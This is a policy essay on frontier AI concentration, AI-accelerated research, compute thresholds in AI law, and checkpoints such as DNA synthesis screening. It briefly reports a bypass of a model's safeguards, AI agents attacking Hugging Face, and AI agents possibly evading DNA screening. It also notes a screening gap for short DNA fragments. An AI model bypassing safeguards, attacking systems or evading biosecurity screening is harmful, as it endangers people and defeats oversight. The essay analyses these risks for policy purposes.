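*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (IFP, 2026) estimates that the five largest American developers have about ten times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Comparisons between whole countries give lower ratios. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Investment plans show a similar gap. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The average for each American company is about nine times Alibaba's annual average.

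### How many developers are at the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count as one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have held the record on Epoch AI's capability index since September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November with 174. If a company can be a few months behind, Moonshot also counts because of its open models.

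In 2024, Sastry and colleagues counted tens of organisations developing frontier AI, but they used a looser standard, so the five in the table don't prove that the number has fallen. The change in membership is clearer. Cloutier and colleagues describe Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier, but the best open models now come from China. Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, but by late 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading index when it came out, behind two American models. A government that bases its rules on a list of named companies would therefore have to keep revising the list.

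### Training costs and copies

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total costs in 2025, including staff, at $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Anthropic now spends about that much on compute every three months. A newcomer can't catch up by paying for one big training run, because frontier developers use most of their compute for experiments to work out what to train. If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, an investor with $10 billion will be able to match only about three weeks of it a year from now.

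Growth that fast probably won't last. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the American securities regulator it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That $448 billion averages a little over $100 billion a year, less than three times the current rate of compute spending, so growth will slow unless Anthropic signs many more contracts. Almost no start-up could afford to spend even at the slower pace.

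Leaders also benefit from running more copies of a model. If two developers have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that developer can run roughly ten times as many copies, and so serve more customers or put more AI agents to work. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this advantage, because others still need the chips to run as many copies. Newer chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents also depend on memory and the connections between chips, which Chinese manufacturers find especially hard to match.

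Even a leading developer can run short of compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage grew 80-fold, on an annualised basis, in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had to rent compute from its rival Elon Musk, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. A developer with less compute has to choose more often between serving customers and training its next model.

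Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while American companies compete with one another. If five American developers evenly split a nine-to-one advantage in compute, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project. Such a project would have to take chips away from every other Chinese company, but a national lead may still overstate the lead of any one developer.

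### AI that speeds up AI research

When AI systems can write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods, a developer can turn compute directly into research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought leading developers' gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to matter much more within a few years. By October, the monthly cost of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used, measured at public prices, was doubling about every month. That can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

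The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

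The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference other than Anthropic pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

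Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Other evidence suggests that AI is still far from replacing researchers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. However, a model that doesn't meet that standard can still save a skilled researcher a great deal of time.

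METR's report covers only one company, so it can't show whether AI-assisted research concentrates the industry. That depends on how much followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader doubles its pace while the follower doesn't speed up. After a year, the follower will be nine months behind, and the gap in ability will have tripled to eighteen months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the lag shrinks to three months and the gap in ability stays the same.

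Followers will probably speed up somewhat, since they can use open models and the leaders' public ones. But they have fewer chips to run them on and can't use the models the leaders keep to themselves.

### Ways in for newcomers

Investors have been willing to finance developers long before they earn enough to pay for their own machines. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the project, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. An outsider can also enter quickly, as SpaceXAI did. It began in 2023 as Musk's start-up xAI and was probably fifth in compute by the end of 2025. But few founders have Musk's money, and Anthropic already had billions in revenue when lenders backed it. A newcomer also has to compete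 with established customers for a limited supply of chips.

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thinks this knowledge could help its rivals. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. But many move the other way, towards the companies with the most compute. Wang argues that American laboratories' revenue helps them attract talented people, including many from China, who come for the chips and colleagues as well as the pay. Researchers who move between leading laboratories spread methods without adding to the number of leaders.

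Price competition from open models could do more, because it threatens the income that pays for the next generation of models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. If customers decide a cheap open model is good enough, the leading companies will have to cut prices or lose business. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which revenue pays for compute, and says fierce competition from open models holds down what AI companies can charge.

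So far, this hasn't stopped the cycle. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Customers seem to pay a high price for the best model while using open ones for easier work. The leaders would be in more trouble if progress slowed, because open models could then catch up and the leaders would have nothing better to sell.

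### Models kept inside the company

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never sell some. The lag between public models therefore understates how far ahead the leaders are. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for three months before its release, the real lag was about five months.

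Unreleased models also affect estimates of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual rate. The internal models make that hard to believe. Anyone relying on public models would have been late to notice a change that METR considers likely.

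A review before release doesn't help with a model that its developer never intends to release. Officials may not know that the model exists, even though it could already be doing research, and a thief could steal it or a careless employee could leak it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside these labs. It proposes publishing how much research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee them and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff.

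Outsiders with that kind of access can reach different conclusions from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-assisted research. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which is practical only because so few companies hold such evidence. Some states and the European Union already require large developers to report on their risks.

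### How Washington used its leverage

The United States has shown how quickly it can act against a single developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the shutdown the next day. Cain writes that the suspension of Fable 5 lasted until 1 July.

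Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. The government's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

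The episode shows that this chokepoint is powerful but imprecise. One letter took a leading model out of use worldwide. No government could do the same to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published four days later. But although the order concerned foreigners, it also cut off Americans, because Anthropic had no quick way to separate the two groups.

The US government has also tried persuasion. On 4 August, it called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which account for much of American frontier development, to the White House to discuss the voluntary system for testing models before release. Cain reports that the framework was largely classified, so the public could learn little about what officials and the companies agreed.

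### The cost of relying on a few companies

If a government can oversee AI only because a few companies build it, it has a reason to keep that number small. OpenAI can meet expensive testing and reporting requirements more easily than a start-up can. Breaking up a dominant company would increase competition, but it would also create more developers to watch. Officials may also come to depend on the leading companies for expertise and information, and hesitate to confront them.

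A few executives decide who can use the most powerful systems. Anthropic, for example, chose which defenders received Mythos Preview. When Hugging Face needed help after OpenAI's agents attacked it, the safeguards on American models hindered it. The June order gave similar power to officials, who could withdraw a product from foreign customers without publishing their reasons. These examples strengthen the argument by Mozilla and other supporters of open models that control should be spread more widely.

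Supporters of oversight can reply that the cost of compute, not regulation, created this concentration, and that leaving the companies alone would not make them less powerful. Governments can also use the leverage that concentration gives them without protecting the largest companies from competition, for instance by applying duties only to those companies and exempting smaller developers.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because concentration reduces the dangers of wide access to a capability but increases the dangers of one developer's lead, especially when the leaders have secret models and their research is accelerating. Outside evaluators can reduce the danger from a lead, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and kept the right to remove what METR most wanted to publish.

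## Legal thresholds measured in computing power

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because the company agreed. A law requiring such scrutiny would have to specify which developers or models it covered. Most legislators who have tried to define this coverage have chosen a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which extra duties apply. The closest precedent is US export controls on supercomputers, which also relied on a single number for computing power. Successive presidents raised the supercomputer limit almost a thousandfold in about eight years.

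### How the supercomputer limit kept rising

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), officials at first kept a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a measure of speed, millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Officials calculated a computer's Mtops from its hardware, mainly the maximum number of operations its processors could perform and the length of the numbers they handled. The calculation did not include software or the buyer's purpose.

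The table combines figures from Goodman and colleagues with later ones from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996, the levels shown are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower limits until August 2000.

| Date of the agreement, rule or announcement | Supercomputer controls began at (Mtops) |
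|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Improvements in ordinary microprocessors forced most of these increases. By the early 1990s, companies that made desktop workstations for engineers legally counted as supercomputer manufacturers. The designers of the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter aircraft, had used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 performed at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops.

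Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, called the control system ineffective for this reason. Exporters needed a licence for any single machine above 28,000 Mtops, but engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 Mtops from parts that needed no licence. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

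The last increase in the table probably came too early. The White House justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together approached 190,000 Mtops, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten companies the White House had named and found only Unisys making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market for it. Defense officials told the auditors that the prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the limit raised. Governments can therefore give up a control too soon as well as too late, especially if they rely on sellers to tell them which products can no longer be controlled.

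Several official reviews recommended abandoning Mtops. In 2006 the government replaced it with another measure of speed, the weighted teraflop, according to GAO, but licensing continued.

### A test for whether any number can work

Goodman and colleagues, whose study the Commerce Department paid for, proposed a way to decide whether a threshold T makes sense:

L < T < U

The lower bound L is the most computing power that a government can't realistically keep from the countries it worries about, because machines that powerful are widely sold or because those countries make their own. The upper bound U is the least computing power needed for the dangerous work. A threshold below L burdens honest sellers without stopping anyone, and one above U leaves some dangerous machines uncontrolled. Once L reaches U, no threshold avoids both problems.

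In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put L at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They found that one group of military research uses required at least about 7,000 Mtops, and that a group of operational uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have protected both groups. But they expected L to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put both groups beyond control within five years.

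The two bounds move towards each other because L rises as chips improve and U falls as programmers find ways to do the same job with fewer operations. New uses can reopen the gap if they need more computing than anyone can easily get, so a government that has lost control of one use may still be able to control a more demanding one. Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls still viable but much weaker in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found it hard to name a use that was extremely important, within a rival's abilities and still dependent on machines that governments could control.

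### The triggers in AI law

Mtops measure how fast a machine can run, while AI thresholds count the total operations used to train a model, on any number of machines and over any length of time. A developer can't lower that total by splitting the work among smaller computers, which closes the loophole that clusters created in the supercomputer controls.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
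|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Disclose safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |

California places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The American executive order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. It set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

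Frontier developers now pass all these thresholds easily. At full speed, the chips OpenAI had in late 2025 could perform 10²⁵ operations in under two hours. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the following months.

The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law (*AI Act Documents*), but it contains no formula for doing so, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The EU amended the Act that year and, among other changes, postponed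 the rules for high-risk AI systems, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its October update. *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ in September 2026. By then the Commission had gained the power to fine developers who ignored their duties.

### Why operations are a poor measure of danger

Better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. If the chips ran at a third of full speed, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, while training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, took about 4 × 10²⁵. On these estimates, only Llama exceeds the European threshold.

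A developer can also make up for less training by having the model work longer on each answer. A model with 100 billion weights, at two operations per weight for every token, uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token reply. Making 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and keeping the best takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many. One H100 at full speed could still do this in about half an hour.

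Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ with enough extra computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The training operations saved would cover about 50 million of the long answers just described. A company with many millions of customers would soon use up that saving, so it might as well train the larger model. An attacker with ten targets would avoid almost all of the training computation. Repeated attempts also help most when a computer can check which one succeeded, as it can with a software exploit.

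Post-training accounted for all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, so the two models probably took similar numbers of training operations, even though one was mediocre at hacking and the other very good. The gap in the law is wider when a different company does the post-training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the second company could use almost 10²⁵, nearly the threshold itself, without taking on those duties.

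Distillation hides compute in a similar way, because most of the effort went into training the teacher. European guidelines do count the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, but this adds little. Suppose a follower collects 100 billion tokens, the amount MiniMax may have obtained from Claude, and the teacher uses a trillion weights for each token. Generating them takes

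2 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²³ operations

This is a fiftieth of the European threshold. The student benefits from the teacher's far larger training run, but that run doesn't count towards the student's total.

### A fixed threshold after two years

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because a model needs just over that many to acquire some dangerous skill. Better methods cut the requirement to a sixth each year, which is one of the middle estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose also that officials are unlikely to notice a 100-day training run on 500 H100s. At a little under half of full speed, those chips perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, and cheaper hardware raises that total 1.4-fold each year. Finally, suppose a software company trains an office assistant on data stripped of anything about hacking or laboratory biology, and its training runs grow fivefold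 a year, as frontier runs have.

| Training operations | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the dangerous skill (U) | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest run likely to go unnoticed (L) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Office assistant | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Within a year, a developer can build the dangerous model with about a sixth of the operations that trigger the law. After two years, the dangerous model needs only 1/36 of the threshold, so the law doesn't cover it but does cover the office assistant. Lowering the threshold no longer helps at that point, because U has fallen below L. If methods improved only threefold a year, U would fall below L after about 2.7 years.

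Better monitoring would delay the crossing. If cloud companies had to report unusual jobs on as few as 50 chips, L would start ten times lower, and the threshold would have a valid setting for about another year. However, officials would have to sort through far more harmless jobs.

Thresholds are more promising for skills that no model yet has. If the leaders' training runs grew fivefold a year, in two years they would be 25 times as large, about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If a new dangerous skill first appears at that size, U for that skill is several hundred times L. A threshold can therefore still help detect new dangers at the leading companies after it has stopped working against the spread of old ones.

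### Moving the number

These two purposes require opposite changes to the threshold. Legislators have to lower it as methods improve to keep covering models with a known skill, but they have to raise it to track the leading developers without burdening everyone else.

Most European proposals would raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, sets out a framework for regular reviews, and Ansari reports that it recommends a threshold of 10²⁶. Indexing would update the threshold automatically, for instance by covering any model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed indexing them. An index needs reliable figures for the largest runs, which developers often keep secret.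 It would also release older models from the law as the largest runs grew, even if those models were still as dangerous.

Indexing the threshold downwards is harder because nobody knows the right rate. If methods improve threefold a year, the threshold has to fall 27-fold in three years to keep covering the same capabilities; at 60-fold a year, it has to fall 216,000-fold. Even the smaller reduction would lower California's threshold to below 4 × 10²⁴ operations, where it would cover many companies with little money for compliance.

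Officials reviewing a threshold can use judgement, which a formula doesn't allow, but such reviews have a poor record. American officials promised in 1990 to review the supercomputer definition every year, but Goodman and colleagues found that they put reviews off until industry pressure built up.

### Testing what a model can do

A legislature could instead apply duties to any model that shows dangerous skills in testing. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published studies on several alternatives to counting operations, including measuring capability, behaviour and the number of users (European Commission, 2025). One proposal combines scores on public benchmarks into a single measure of general capability and sets a threshold on it.

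A capability test measures danger more directly than a computing threshold does, and it works however the developer produced the model. It would have distinguished GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. But each danger needs its own trustworthy test, and developers can easily train models to do well on public benchmarks. Testers also have to decide how much computing power to give the model for each answer, since a model that fails in one attempt may succeed in a hundred. If a company fine-tunes the model after the test, the result may no longer apply.

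Another weakness is that nobody can test a model until it exists. Before training starts, however, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, so Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the initial training.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal to count a model's users. This measure suits harms that grow with a model's audience, such as influence on public debate, but it would miss a model that a company uses only internally or one that a few criminals run on their own machines.

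### Counting inference

The existing thresholds don't count computing done after training. Counting all of a model's inference toward them would mostly identify popular products. Fireworks, for instance, processes 40 trillion tokens a day for users of open models. If those models use 100 billion weights per token on average, that takes about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a day, enough to reach the European training threshold about every 30 hours.

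A better trigger would be the amount of computing a customer uses on one task, or a pattern of requests that suggests an attack. Cloud companies and model providers would have to identify customers and keep detailed records of use. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting inference and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, mostly for billing or security. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government that ran the models itself.

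Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training, because a log of requests can reveal what someone asked a medical chatbot, whereas records of a training run show that a company is building a model. Inference logs miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, and these are the users for whom extra inference is the best substitute for a large training run.

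### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that governments should place duties on large frontier developers as companies, not on individual models. The duties could depend on how much a company spends each year on AI research and development. Such a rule could cover all of a developer's work, including its security, research methods and unreleased models. It would still work if training techniques changed, and spending is easier to check than computing operations are to count.

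Revenue is a weaker trigger than spending because a start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and stay below California's $500 million revenue threshold. But a spending rule would have to count subsidiaries together, since a conglomerate might divide its research among them, and officials would have to decide which costs count as AI research.

The biggest weakness of this approach is that it depends on large developers remaining the main source of danger. Z.ai spends a small fraction of what Anthropic does on compute, so a spending threshold meant to cover the richest American companies could easily leave out Z.ai, even though it published GLM-5.3. A threshold low enough to include Z.ai would still leave out whoever post-trains GLM-5.3 next.

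Rules that depend on who someone is also take work to enforce. Between 1996 and 2000, the supercomputer controls set lower limits for military buyers. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections by January 2002. Large AI developers are much easier to find than a resold computer, so such rules should work better for them than for the companies and individuals who modify their models.

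### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that they are an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Few of them think that the number of operations used in training measures how dangerous a model is. A developer can calculate with simple arithmetic, before training begins, whether a model will cross the threshold, and most companies never come near it. Ansari considers thresholds insufficient but still thinks they are useful for choosing which models to examine.

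The strength of this defence depends on how the law treats models above the threshold. If developers only have to notify a regulator and run some tests, wrongly including the office assistant does little harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and other experts would also let developers rebut the presumption that a large model is risky, according to Bertuzzi. If crossing the threshold meant a ban or a year's delay, the same mistake would do much more harm, and legislators would need a much better measure.

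Nobody looks more closely at a model that falls below the threshold, so a filter's omissions can't be corrected in the same way. The Commission may designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it first has to learn that the model exists and why it matters. Otherwise, as Kembery pointed out in 2024, the developer alone decides whether the model is safe to release.

Even for models above the threshold, officials depend on what developers tell them. In November 2026, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An export official in 1995 could work out a computer's Mtops from its published specifications, but nobody can determine how many operations went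 into training a model by inspecting its finished weights.

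## Controls and defences that work after a capability has spread

A regulator may not know how much computation went into training a model, or who has a copy, but can still control some of the things people need before they can do harm with it. Someone with a design for a virus still needs the DNA to be made, and a fraudster still has to get money out of a victim's bank. Often only a few organisations provide these services.

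### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three and aims to reduce the damage from a capability that has already spread.

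Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can help avoid the attack by making staff contact details hard to find, and the state can help by making punishment likely. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can defend itself by training staff and by requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones are a remedy because they make the stolen material less useful. Bernardi and colleagues apply this scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy to three larger threats.

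| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminalise it; check that account holders are human | Trace where images and recordings came from | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals | Prosecute attackers across borders | Use AI to find and repair flaws | Keep backup power and practise restarting the grid |
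| AI systems making high-stakes decisions unsupervised | Limit automation until the systems prove trustworthy | Require human approval and audits | Remove harmful systems from their posts |

They offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. They call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking the results. Societies have often been slow to do this. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

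### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is about how long a society has to adapt. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that each measure may be useful, but does not accept that together they can hold back a given capability indefinitely.

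Toner compares AI with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

Toner would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, to be spent on preparing defences. There are two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the spread, for instance by keeping a new model private for a while, and researchers can forecast the capability before any model has it. If F is the warning a forecast gives, B is the time the capability takes to spread and D is the time a defence takes to put in place, the defence is ready when

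F + B ≥ D

Defenders had roughly five months before GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's restricted hacking model. With that much time, a defence that takes three years needs another 31 months of warning.

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. The technique could be an ordinary one, since GLM-5.3 needed only more post-training.

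### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA synthesis orders is the best-developed checkpoint between a model and a harm. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can make whole genes. Private groups began writing software to catch dangerous orders after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

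Software for screening synthetic DNA orders compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order some of the sequences a terrorist might want.

In 2024, the US government made screening a condition of its life-sciences funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The table's information on the old rules comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Its information on the new ones comes mainly from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit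 that works on nuclear and biological threats.

| | 2024 rules | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers screen | Every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Who checks the screening | Mainly the suppliers themselves | NIST, the government's standards agency, tests the screeners |
| Machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | Covers their sale | Also requires new machines to refuse jobs that no verified screener has authorised |
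| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |

According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from a public list of approved suppliers. Those suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

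The rules don't take full effect until October 2027, and they won't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with some customers covered by the rules may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" in Britain. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers.

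*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants to achieve by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who knew which suppliers made up the other 28% could order from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose, so that buyers cannot identify those suppliers.

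Some weaknesses in the controls on synthetic DNA are technical. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), points out that the new US policy exempts pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides, which a determined buyer could order separately and join. Monrad and colleagues report that new assembly methods have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may get past many current screening systems unless the makers of those systems improve them. DNA printers already in laboratories are another gap, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. As far as Monrad and colleagues know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

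Money and politics may matter as much. The policy requires NIST to write standards, test screeners and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, but only if funding is available. A future president could also revise the policy, as Trump revised the previous one.

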